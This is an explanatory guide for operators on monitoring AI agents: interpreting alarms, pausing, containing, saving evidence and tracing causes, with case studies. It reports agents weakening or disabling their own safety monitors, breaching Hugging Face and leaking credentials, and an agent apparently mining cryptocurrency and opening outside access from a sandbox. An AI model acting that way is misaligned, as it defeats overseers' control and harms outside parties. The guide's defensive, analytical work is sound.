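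The share of false alarms on a benchmark gives an operator almost no idea of what to expect at work unless the base rate of dangerous tasks is similar. A poor monitor might flag 80% of dangerous tasks and 60% of safe ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 43% of its alarms would be false. On the company's 200,000 daily tasks, it would raise about 120,000 alarms, of which 16 would be real. The two reviews also counted different things. Snowflake's detector looked for cyber misuse by users and its reviewers left some cases open, while every trajectory in the benchmarks had a label.

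### How context changes the estimate

A precision of 0.8% is an average over all of a monitor's alarms, and an engineer usually knows more about the specific alarm she is investigating. Each further fact again multiplies the odds that the alarm is real, by the fact's frequency among real alarms divided by its frequency among false ones.

The engineer can attribute an alarm to a scheduled test, the most tempting explanation, only after finding the task that triggered it in the test team's own list. Suppose the company's alarms come evenly through the day, 84 an hour, and the security team is running a test that adds another 84. Half of that hour's alarms are then tests, so the chance that any one of them is a real danger only halves, from 0.8% to 0.4%. If she dismisses everything that arrives during the test, she will also dismiss any real attack.

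A recent model update can make the monitor less accurate or change how the agents behave. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, daily alarms triple to about 6,000 and precision drops to 0.3%. If the number of dangerous tasks rises tenfold instead, to 200, precision rises to 7%, but daily alarms rise only from 2,016 to about 2,158. A jump in alarms after an update is therefore more likely to come from the monitor than from the agents, and a steady number doesn't show that the new model is as safe as the old one. The company can tell the two causes apart by having the new model do tasks known to be safe and running the monitor on them.

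Several alarms at once usually have a common cause. With an average of 84 alarms an hour, chance alone would move the number up or down by about 9, so an hour with 200 alarms needs another explanation. One attack might have reached many agents, or somebody might have changed the format of a log, and the count alone doesn't show which. Because alarms can share a cause, ten alarms about ten tasks with the same prompt may be only one piece of evidence. Alarms from different kinds of signal about the same task are stronger evidence, as long as the signals don't share a source.

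Operators should distinguish two meanings of severity: how high the alarm's score is, and how bad the danger would be if it were real. In the earlier threshold test, higher scores were stronger evidence of danger. Scores between 0.90 and 0.95 occurred in 28% of the dangerous tasks and 0.7% of the safe ones, a ratio of 40. Scores above 0.95 occurred in 30% and 0.2%, a ratio of 150, though that rests on only two false alarms. A worse potential danger doesn't make the alarm more likely to be true, but it does make a mistake more harmful. An engineer might therefore sensibly give a 1% chance of stolen customer data more attention than a 30% chance of a deleted test file.

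IT Brief UK reports that during OpenAI's five months of monitoring, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which the company reserves for cases such as coherent scheming. If an alarm did reach that level, the operator would have no earlier ones to compare it with, and it could indicate either a real danger of that kind or a fault in the monitor that hadn't shown up before.

A signal's history helps if people have recorded it honestly. If a rule has fired 200 times on similar tasks and every investigation found a false alarm, the company can be 95% confident that the rule's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is below about 1.5%. Suppose instead that a signal has stayed silent through 100,000 safe tasks, and staged tests show that it catches 30% of dangers. Its false-alarm rate is then probably below 3 in 100,000, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by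 10,000 or more. If 20 in 200,000 tasks are dangerous, an alarm makes danger at least about as likely as not. This calculation assumes that the signal hasn't changed, so an engineer should check for recent changes to the detector before she treats the long silence as evidence that the alarm is credible.

### What repeated false alarms do to people

Someone who dismissed all 2,016 of the company's alarms unread would be right 99.2% of the time and would miss every danger. People who get many false alarms learn to do roughly that. Axelsson drew on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. He thought a security officer would learn to ignore such alarms even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

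His evidence was indirect, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection when he wrote, and he called for more research. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* also cites a 2017 study by Chancey and colleagues as evidence that repeated false warnings erode trust and make people less willing to respond to later ones. Neither source has data on people who watch AI agents, so it is best to treat the 50% figure as a warning and not as a limit below which an operator is safe.

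Attackers can exploit the habit of ignoring alarms. Axelsson mentions old advice about burglar alarms, in print by 1948, that an intruder should come during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

Ignoring alarms also makes the records less accurate. If tired staff close alarms as false without investigating, the monitor's measured precision falls, which seems to justify ignoring more of them. An operator can check for this by having a second person investigate a random sample of closed alarms.

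*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma between the costs of acting on every signal, when so many are false, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. It proposes a "waiting-time policy", which sets out in advance how to respond to signals. An AI operator can likewise decide beforehand which alarms justify an interruption and which can wait until morning, so that the choice doesn't depend on how many false alarms the engineer has had that night.

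### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule also applies to tasks that raise no alarm. In the company's example, these are 197,980 safe tasks and 4 dangerous ones, so a task without an alarm has about a 1 in 49,500 chance of being dangerous. That is about one-fifth of the 1 in 10,000 chance before the monitor checked it.

Axelsson found that the chance of there being no intrusion on his network when no alarm sounded was close to 100% whatever the detection rate, and he saw no cause for concern in it. But such figures are high almost entirely because danger is rare. With the company's monitor switched off, 99.99% of silent tasks would still be safe, because that is the share of safe tasks overall. Switching it on raises the figure only to 99.998%. To see what the monitor adds, an operator has to look at how many of the 20 dangerous tasks it missed, which was 4.

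Employees sometimes notice dangers that a monitor has missed. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and others they had not. This is a useful test because the employees' reports didn't come from the monitor. But employees report only what they notice, so the test shows little about how well the monitor detects dangers that are hard for people to see.

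Silence may also mean that the monitor has stopped working, and this is harder to detect when the monitor normally raises few false alarms. If a monitor usually raises 2,000 alarms a day, a day without any can only be a fault. Suppose instead that a monitor usually raises one alarm a day, and that there is a 1% chance it has failed. A working monitor would stay silent for a whole week with probability e⁻⁷, or about 0.09%, so after a silent week the chance of a failure is about 92%. If the monitor usually raises one alarm a year, as a good tripwire might, a silent week leaves the chance of a failure at about 1%.

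Evidence emerged in October 2026 that AI agents can cause monitoring failures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's monitoring during internal coding tasks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Ghaffary's (2026) *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* reports that the company was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

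When an agent removes a monitor, the operator faces the same practical problem whether the agent misread an instruction or acted for some other reason, because no alarm appears in either case.

### Testing that an alarm still works

The remedy is to set off the alarm on purpose. The company can run a staged dangerous task through its systems every day and confirm that the engineer's phone rings. If failures are equally likely at any time, a daily test detects one after half a day on average. The test has to cover the whole chain, from the agent's activity to the phone, because a test that only feeds a high score into the paging program would pass even if the program that computes the scores had crashed. The test should also run at varying times, because staff will learn to ignore an alarm that comes at the same time every day.

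One obvious test case can show that the monitor is running, but not whether it has become worse at catching subtle dangers. To check that, the company needs a varied set of test cases. If the monitor normally catches 80% of such cases, it should catch about 16 out of 20. A monitor still working at that rate would catch 10 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time, so the company should investigate a result that low.

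Past incidents make good test cases because, unlike invented ones, they involve behaviour that really occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI used a new monitoring system while replaying a small set of internal situations in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. However, developers who know the old incidents may build the monitor around them, and a good result is then weaker evidence of how the monitor will handle the next incident.

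Failed tests must be recorded. Snowflake records dropped inputs, empty responses and unreadable output as failures, not as harmless results. Its reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and later entries can't overwrite earlier ones. An operator should keep such records, the alarm's settings and the list of planned tests where the monitored agent can't access them, as with its logs. Comparing the list with the alarms that arrived will then show a gap even if the agent's own account doesn't mention one.

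Operators can also design a control so that its failure stops the work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes OpenAI's Control Room, a central service that must authorise each request a research job makes to a model. If the service becomes unavailable, the system denies all requests, so operators can't mistake a failed control for an absence of alarms. However, an ordinary breakdown also halts safe work. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models rather than in the code of individual research jobs, which changes often and which agents may be editing.

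Control Room protects only the models connected to it. A model running outside it would send it no permission requests, so it would trigger neither a refusal nor an alarm. OpenAI continuously checks for such models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian).

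## The first response: pausing, containing and keeping evidence

A working alarm only notifies someone. The engineer paged at night then has to decide what to do about an agent that is still running, knowing that the alarm is probably false.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies a pause

Suppose an alarm has passed both of the company's checks, and the same things tend to fool both, so only 3.5% of such alarms are real. If this one is real, a pause will prevent 5 million dollars' worth of harm. Whether it is real or not, the pause will cost 50,000 dollars in lost work. Write p for the chance that the alarm is real, h for the harm that a pause would prevent and c for the cost of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile when

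p × h > c.

Here p × h is 0.035 × 5,000,000 = 175,000 dollars, three and a half times the cost, so the engineer should pause the agent. The break-even value of p is c / h, or 1%. An alarm from the first check alone would fall just short of this, because its precision is 0.8%.

An engineer who follows this rule will stop safe work about 28 times for each real danger. Together with the justified pause, these stops cost about $1.4 million and prevent $5 million in harm.

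The formula compares pausing now with never pausing, but the engineer can also investigate first. Suppose a ten-minute check would show whether the alarm is real, and a dangerous agent could do 1 million dollars of harm in that time. If the alarm is false, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, waiting costs 1,050,000 dollars, including 50,000 dollars for the pause that follows. With a 3.5% chance that the alarm is real, waiting costs 36,750 dollars on average, which is less than the 50,000 dollars for pausing at once. If the agent could do 2 million dollars of harm in that time, the average rises to 71,750 dollars, and she should pause first.

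The value of h is usually a guess, and it shrinks as the harm occurs. If some of the customer data has left the company, a pause can protect only the rest. If h were 500,000 dollars, the break-even chance would be 10% and the answer would be different. The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. The company pays for the pause, but the harm may fall on outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely. Some harms, such as injuries, are hard to express in money.

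### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Few people can estimate p and h in the middle of the night, so an operator can set a rule in advance for what staff should do when they don't know whether an alarm is real. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes monitors that examine its models' written reasoning and actions. A connected system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. The company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),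 this second period starts when the responders get the page. If the page took 30 minutes to reach them, an agent could keep working for an hour after the activity was detected.

Under the rule, the experiment continues only if somebody shows that the alarm is false, so a responder who isn't sure no longer has to justify stopping a colleague's work. This makes sense for the most severe alerts because their break-even chance is so low. With h at 50 million dollars and c still at 50,000, it would be 0.1%, and few alarms that haven't been ruled out after half an hour of investigation are that unlikely to be real.

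Half an hour may still be too long. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and, only 29 minutes later, shared the company's production credentials on a message board. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so another incident might give less warning.

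Responders who get a page can end the relevant experiments. In August, however, OpenAI was still clarifying who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It was also still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, and tools to halt evaluations across the whole company by workload, agent or type. The company eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

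How much the rule disrupts work depends on how many false alarms staff can clear in time. If ten severe alerts come in each week and staff clear seven within half an hour, three experiments will stop, probably all of them harmless. A stopped training run may also lose the work done since its last save. "Conclusively" is a demanding standard for a long trajectory, which may take more than 30 minutes just to read. Under that pressure, responders may call an alarm false too soon, or developers may classify fewer alerts as severe. Any second check of closed alarms should therefore include some that staff cleared shortly before the deadline.

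Longer pauses are far more disruptive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI attributes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" to its wider programme of security work. The company decided on the two-week pause separately, whereas the 30-minute rule applies only to the activity that raised the alarm.

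### Two car crashes

A rule of stopping when in doubt assumes that stopping is safe and that the system will stop. An automatic response can go wrong, as it did in two crashes involving self-driving cars. It came too late in one and did more than stop the car in the other.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

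| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second "action suppression" begins |
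| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system held back braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. But nothing alerted her when that second began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about one second before the crash.

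Removing the suppression, which took up most of the last 1.2 seconds, would not have been enough to prevent the crash. By then the system could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake at maximum force if that would only make a collision less severe. The main difference would have been that the operator was alerted one second earlier.

Hard braking could still have reduced the harm. A car that starts at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance s has a remaining speed of

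√(v² − 2as).

From the NTSB's figures, v was 19.3 metres per second and s was about 22.3 metres. At the system's maximum braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph instead of 39. That assumes full braking from the first instant, but the system limited how quickly braking could increase, which would have raised the impact speed to 30 mph or more. Uber has since changed the design so that the car brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

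Uber had dealt with false alarms by delaying the response to every alarm, real or false. In Tempe, the delay was too long for the time available. Uber also had little reason to delay the alert along with the braking, since a false alert would have been a nuisance, while unnecessary emergency braking could cause an accident. An AI operator can notify someone of an alarm immediately, even if a more disruptive response has to wait for confirmation.

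The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it hired.

The car's software used its tracking of nearby objects to work out where the impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the crash as a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

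The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered another stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had wrongly detected a side impact and carried out the planned response to one.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term means only a stable stopped position, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and it made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. A short wait would at least have given them a chance to intervene,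 although their video was slightly delayed.

Waiting can also cause problems. Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the design. After the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

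With AI agents, the equivalent of pulling over is an automatic clean-up, such as deleting temporary files, undoing recent changes or restarting a service. A clean-up can spread the damage or destroy evidence if the software has misidentified the problem. Freezing the agent is usually safer, because a person can then look before anything else changes. But an agent frozen halfway through moving 10,000 customer records may leave some of them in neither database. Task designers should therefore mark the points where a task can safely stop, and the value of c should include the damage from stopping at any other point.

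### Containment in steps

Containing a danger means stopping it from spreading while its cause is still unknown. Pausing is one of several ways to do this, and the engineer can choose or combine them according to how much harm each would prevent.

| Step | What it limits | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and watch closely | Nothing yet | A real danger continues |
| Require approval for each action | Actions that a reviewer recognises as harmful | Slow work, and reviewers may approve without reading |
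| Cut the network connection | Data leaving the machine and attacks on other systems | Unfinished transfers |
| Freeze the agent | The agent's own further actions | Half-finished work |
| Revoke its credentials | Use of its passwords and keys, including copies elsewhere | Other programs that share them stop working |
| Stop all agents with the same model or settings | The same fault in other agents | Widespread loss of work |

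The same formula applies to each additional step. Suppose that cutting the network costs 2,000 dollars and prevents 4 million of the 5 million dollars in harm. With p at 3.5%, that saves 140,000 dollars on average, far more than it costs. Freezing the agent as well would cost another 48,000 dollars and prevent the last million, which saves only 35,000 dollars on average. Pausing was better than doing nothing, but cutting the network alone is better still. If the engineer then finds evidence that raises p above 4.8%, she should freeze the agent too.

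A narrow containment step can miss part of the problem. Freezing an agent doesn't stop a separate program it has already started, and disconnecting one machine isn't enough if the agent has copied a password to another. An agent that loses one route may also look for a different one, so staff should keep monitoring it after each step.

OpenAI widened its containment over several days in July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages. Later that day, the company blocked the evaluation the agents had been working on and, at first, all outbound network access from that research environment. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the affected family of models and locked down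 their weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another, little-used version from the same family, which it had identified only after the earlier shutdown. An up-to-date list of every running copy would make such an omission less likely.

When the extent of a problem is unclear, an operator can also stop broadly at first and then restart whatever it has cleared. Koopman criticises Cruise for keeping the rest of its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive described as an extremely rare event. The recall later showed that hundreds of other cars had the same flaw. Stopping one car, or one agent, gives little protection if many others run the same faulty software.

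### What to save before a restart

A restart can erase the evidence that an investigator needs. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised software service in early July, it also cleared the message board that its agents had been using. It had preserved the old storage first, so it still had a record to examine. For an alarm about an agent, the operator should save the following before restarting anything:

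- The full trajectory, with the complete text of whatever the agent read. A link to a web page isn't enough, because the page may have changed by morning.
- The exact version of the model, along with the version of the monitor and its threshold. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and the new version may not repeat the behaviour.
- The settings and random seeds. A language model usually chooses each token at random, with probabilities that it has computed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates those random choices, and settings such as the "temperature" control how often it picks a less likely token.
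- The activations, if the system recorded them. They show what a probe responded to and allow someone to recalculate its score.
- The system logs, with a note of how far each clock was from the correct time.
- A copy of the environment, including files, installed software, permissions, running programs and the contents of memory.

Saving all the activations is often impractical. In Llama-3.3-70B, each of the 80 layers has 8,192 activations per token. At two bytes each, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a trajectory of 100,000 tokens. Saving a single layer would take 1.6 gigabytes. If nobody saved the activations, an investigator can recompute them by running the exact same model on the saved text. Small rounding differences may remain, because parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order. For the same reason, saving the seed doesn't guarantee that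 a rerun will produce the same text.

The clocks matter because many explanations depend on the order of events. Suppose a website logged that it refused an agent's request at 02:40:10, and the agent's log shows that it tried a different route at 02:39:50. The agent seems to have tried the second route before the refusal. But if the website's clock was 30 seconds fast, the refusal actually came at 02:39:40, and the agent may have been trying to get around it. Staff should record the difference between the clocks and leave the original times unchanged. OpenAI's published timeline gives every event in UTC, the international standard time, which avoids confusion between time zones.

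Memory is the most urgent evidence to save, because its contents usually disappear when a machine shuts down. If the machine supports it, the engineer can cut the network, freeze the running programs, copy the memory and disk, and only then shut the machine down. She shouldn't delay an urgent stop to get a perfect copy. If data is leaving the company, she can cut the network in seconds, which normally leaves the memory intact.

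The NIST guidance by Nelson and colleagues calls for organisations to collect incident data and preserve its integrity and provenance (a record of its origin). The same applies to records of responders' actions, since an investigator might otherwise mistake a responder's command for the agent's. The guidance covers cybersecurity in general, so an AI operator also has to collect items such as seeds and activations. To protect the evidence's integrity, staff can compute a hash of each file and store the hash separately. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, and recomputing it will almost certainly give a different string if anyone has altered the file.

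The copies may be dangerous because they can contain passwords, private data or the model that caused the alarm. OpenAI moved the affected model versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

Saved files can also reveal unexpected connections. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. This helped both companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

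Somebody also has to look at the saved evidence. The investigation Cruise published found that the full video of the crash, which showed the car dragging the woman, was available at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all of the car's other data. By then, an engineer had worked out from other records that the car had moved with her underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Koopman notes that the remote staff had known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company had no reliable way to tell the team in charge of the response. The first responder to an AI alarm should therefore write down what she saw, what she changed and where she put the evidence, and give the note directly to the investigator.

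## Tracing an alarm to its source

The investigator starts with the saved evidence and the first responder's note, and works back to what caused the activity. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at 01:20 because a machine that runs 40 of the company's agents has sent 60 megabytes to an unfamiliar address. The engineer on duty cuts the machine's network connection, and a colleague takes over the case in the morning.

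### The order of the steps

He first confirms that the detector measured correctly, because the other steps are pointless if nothing left the machine. The firewall's log also shows 60 megabytes going to that address. He recomputes the score from the saved data and gets the same value, so the monitor applied its rule correctly. For a probe alarm, which has no second log, he could run the same model on the saved text again, find the tokens that raised the score and check whether the score stays high when he rewords them.

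Next the investigator puts the events from all the records into one timeline, corrects for differences between the clocks, and notes where each entry comes from. The timeline has to begin well before the alarm.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 00:55 | Agent 17 downloads a new version of a charting library | Agent's tool calls |
| 01:18 | Agent 17 runs the library's tests | Agent's tool calls |
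| 01:19 | A program starts reading files outside the task's folder | Operating system |
| 01:20 | 60 megabytes leave the machine | Firewall |
| 01:24 | Agent 17 writes that the update worked and all tests passed | Agent's note |

The third step is to identify which process or agent acted. All 40 agents share the machine's network address, so the firewall log identifies only the machine. The operating system's records link the upload to a program, and that program to the command that started it, which was agent 17's test run. If either link were missing, the investigator would have to consider all 40 agents. Paul Reid of AttackIQ told IT Brew that many organisations lack the tools to follow data as it moves through their systems.

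Knowing which agent acted doesn't establish who caused the action. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that their owners and other people could contact by email and chat. Their methods included impersonation and instructions planted in outside material and in the agents' memory. An instruction may have been planted in memory before the task that raised the alarm, so the investigator may have to read back past the start of that task's trajectory.

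He then finds out what the agent had been asked and allowed to do. Agent 17's assignment was to update the library and run its tests. Its written scope covered two package repositories, but the machine's settings let it reach any address. The upload therefore fell outside both the assignment and the scope, although no control blocked it. Jon Baker, also of AttackIQ, suggests asking the same questions one would ask about an employee, such as whether the agent is using unusual resources or attempting operations that don't fit its role.

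*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The documentation includes change logs, which matter because someone may have edited the agent's instructions or permissions between the alarm and the investigation.

Finally, before comparing explanations, the investigator looks for other occurrences. He searches the raw logs, because a list of past alarms would leave out everything below the threshold. He finds nine other agent runs that had installed the same version of the library. Eight had sent data to the same address, though too little to raise an alarm, and the ninth had no internet access. None of 3,000 runs with the older version had contacted the address. A developer had also installed the new version on a laptop with no AI agent, and the laptop had sent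 data there too.

### Comparing the explanations

Most alarms fit several explanations at first. The investigator needs a finding that one explanation predicts and the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Check that separates it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fault | The activity never happened, or the monitor misread it | Compare the raw data with a record from another system, and recompute the score |
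| Legitimate but rare work | Somebody assigned the work before the alarm | Find the assignment, with its date, in a record that the agent can't edit |
| Authorised test | The time, machine and account match a planned test | Find this particular test in the test team's own list |
| Infrastructure fault | The problem began with a change to the system and also affects machines without the agent | Compare machines with and without the agent, and reverse the change on one of them |
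| Outside attacker | There are signs of entry, or of planted text or code, before the activity | Trace logins, files and software back to their origin |
| Misuse by a user | A valid account asked for the activity | Read the full request, and check that the account's owner sent it |
| Agent exceeding its task | The agent chose the action, and nothing it received asked for it | Read all of its inputs and the exact commands, and check what any outside code did |

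In the invented case, a laptop without an agent made the same upload, which should not have happened if agent 17 had decided to upload the files. The likely explanation is that an outside attacker hid the upload in the new version of the library.

Several explanations can be partly right. The attacker supplied the code, the agent ran it, and an open network setting let the data out. Removing the library stops this attack, but the open network setting would still let another attack send data out.

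Establishing that an agent exceeded its task is especially hard because the investigator has to show that no user, planted text or outside program caused the action. An incomplete record can make it look as if none did. For example, an investigator who has read the agent's instructions but not the 300 files it opened can't yet rule out an instruction in one of those files.

The first plausible cause an investigator finds may not be what set off the alarm. The investigator here could have noticed the open network setting within minutes and closed the case as an infrastructure fault. But suppose 30% of the company's machines have the same setting. If it caused the alarm, he is certain to find it on this machine, and if it didn't, he still has a 30% chance of finding it. Finding it therefore multiplies the odds that it was the cause by 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If he gave it a 20% chance of being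 the cause beforehand, that chance is now about 45%, so some other cause is still slightly more likely. The setting also can't explain what sent the data.

### Matching independent records

Investigators often connect an agent to an event by showing that the two happened at the same time. How much a match is worth depends on how easily it could have come about by chance. Suppose each agent starts a command every 20 seconds on average, at random moments, and the investigator counts anything within two seconds before or after the upload as a match. With m agents, λ commands per second from each and a window of w seconds, the chance of at least one match is

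1 − e^(−mλw).

For one agent, mλw is 1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the chance is 18%. For all 40 agents, the chance is 99.97%, so finding that some agent on the machine started a command at about the right time is almost no evidence of the alarm's source.

Repeated matches with the same agent are much stronger evidence than a single match. If ten uploads happened at unrelated times, the chance that all ten would match one particular agent's commands is about 1 in 26 million. If an investigator picked that agent out of 40 because it matched, the chance has to be multiplied by as much as 40, which raises it to about 1 in 650,000.

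Even a match that can't be chance doesn't establish the cause. Agent 17's command did start the upload, but the agent had no part in choosing to upload anything. A scheduled job could also start the agents and an unrelated backup at the same moment every hour. The investigator should therefore also count the commands that were not followed by an upload. If agent 17 ran the same test command 5,000 times and data left the machine ten times, something else must have been different those ten times.

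Two records support each other only if the same mistake couldn't have produced both. A firewall log and a dashboard that displays the firewall log count as one record. A firewall log and the operating system's list of running programs are stronger evidence because different software produces them, and stronger still when they agree on details other than time, such as the destination and the amount of data.

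The agent's own account is not a substitute for a separate record. Agent 17's note was accurate but incomplete. The tests had passed, but the agent couldn't see what the library did in the background. Asking it the next morning wouldn't help much, because a new session has only the information it is given and can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is right. Its explanation needs the same checking whether it admits or denies a fault.

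This caution applies to the agent's descriptions of its work. A protected log of its commands is better evidence.

### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an incident that shows how far an investigation can get by matching records. The team was developing ROME, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents. Part of the development used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from other systems.

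Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and others were traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, the use of computing power to earn digital money. One faulty rule was unlikely to trigger such different alarms, so a detector fault became a less likely explanation. The team also observed that computing capacity reserved for its own work was being used for mining, so the evidence didn't rest on traffic patterns alone.

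The team first suspected misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. A break-in was a reasonable guess because outsiders had previously targeted rented Alibaba Cloud machines for cryptocurrency mining, as ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes.

The violations then recurred in several runs, with no clear pattern in time. This is evidence against a scheduled job or test and against a single accident, but it does little to rule out an intruder, who can act at irregular times.

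Next, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with specific episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. This made it less likely that the cause was a fault unrelated to the agents, such as a broken background program, or an intruder with separate access. It is hard to judge how much less likely, because the team's platform can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so some agent is running code at almost any moment. A match with specific episodes is stronger evidence than a match with agents running code in general, but the team doesn't explain how it selected those episodes.

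The team found the strongest evidence in the model's logs for those episodes, where they saw the agent start the tool calls and code that led to the network activity. An intruder using a separate login would not normally leave traces in the agent's own calls, so this was further evidence against an ordinary break-in.

Finally, the team reports that the task prompts didn't ask for any of this activity and that the tasks didn't require it. If so, legitimate work and a user's direct request are both unlikely explanations. But an agent also reads files and tool outputs, which can contain instructions too.

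The misconfigured controls that were originally suspected can't explain who generated the traffic, but they may still explain why the sandbox didn't contain it. The platform applies network rules to each sandbox, so either the rules allowed the connections or something failed to enforce them. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers later added tighter restrictions and changed the training.

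### What a sceptic can still believe

The team's two-paragraph account of the investigation contains no log entries, commands or dates. It also omits the number of violations, the share that matched an agent's activity and the number of similar episodes that raised no alarm, so "consistently" could mean 12 matches out of 12 or 80 out of 100. The team also combined the logs from its whole dataset and analysed them statistically, but from that wider search it published only the resulting categories of unsafe behaviour.

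It is unclear which model was responsible. The account mentions training records and reinforcement learning, which points to ROME. But it appears in a section about preparing training data, and it places the incident at the stage when the team was generating trajectories. The team used several language models for that work, and elsewhere names Anthropic's Claude and a large Qwen model as sources of trajectories. The word "agent" could refer to any of these models.

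A sceptical reader in the online discussion *sfv's Shortform* proposed that the agent had installed a malicious software package, as agent 17 did. The reader based this partly on the most striking event in the account, in which an Alibaba Cloud machine opened a connection to an outside address that allowed remote access from that address. The reader pointed out that such a connection would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker.

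This explanation fits the timestamps and most of what the team says about the logs. If an agent runs an installation command and the package starts mining, the agent's command led to the mining. The programming tasks also brought in plenty of outside code, because the team drew them from more than 20,000 public repositories. In tests built after the incident, the team used malicious files and vulnerable dependencies to mislead agents. Its account doesn't mention whether anyone looked for such files or dependencies in the original episodes.

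The team describes the agent itself as having set up and used the outside connection, which is some evidence against the package as the cause. If the agent's commands explicitly set up the connection, a hidden program isn't needed to explain it. Planted instructions could still explain it, since an agent following them would also have written the commands itself.

Both possibilities have precedents, so only the details of this case can show which one occurred. *CheatBench* (2026) cites incidents and controlled tests in which agents trained with reinforcement learning accessed unauthorised information, tried to evade monitoring and broke out of sandboxes. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from China's cybersecurity centre CNCERT that malicious add-ons for AI tools can trick users into running mining software.

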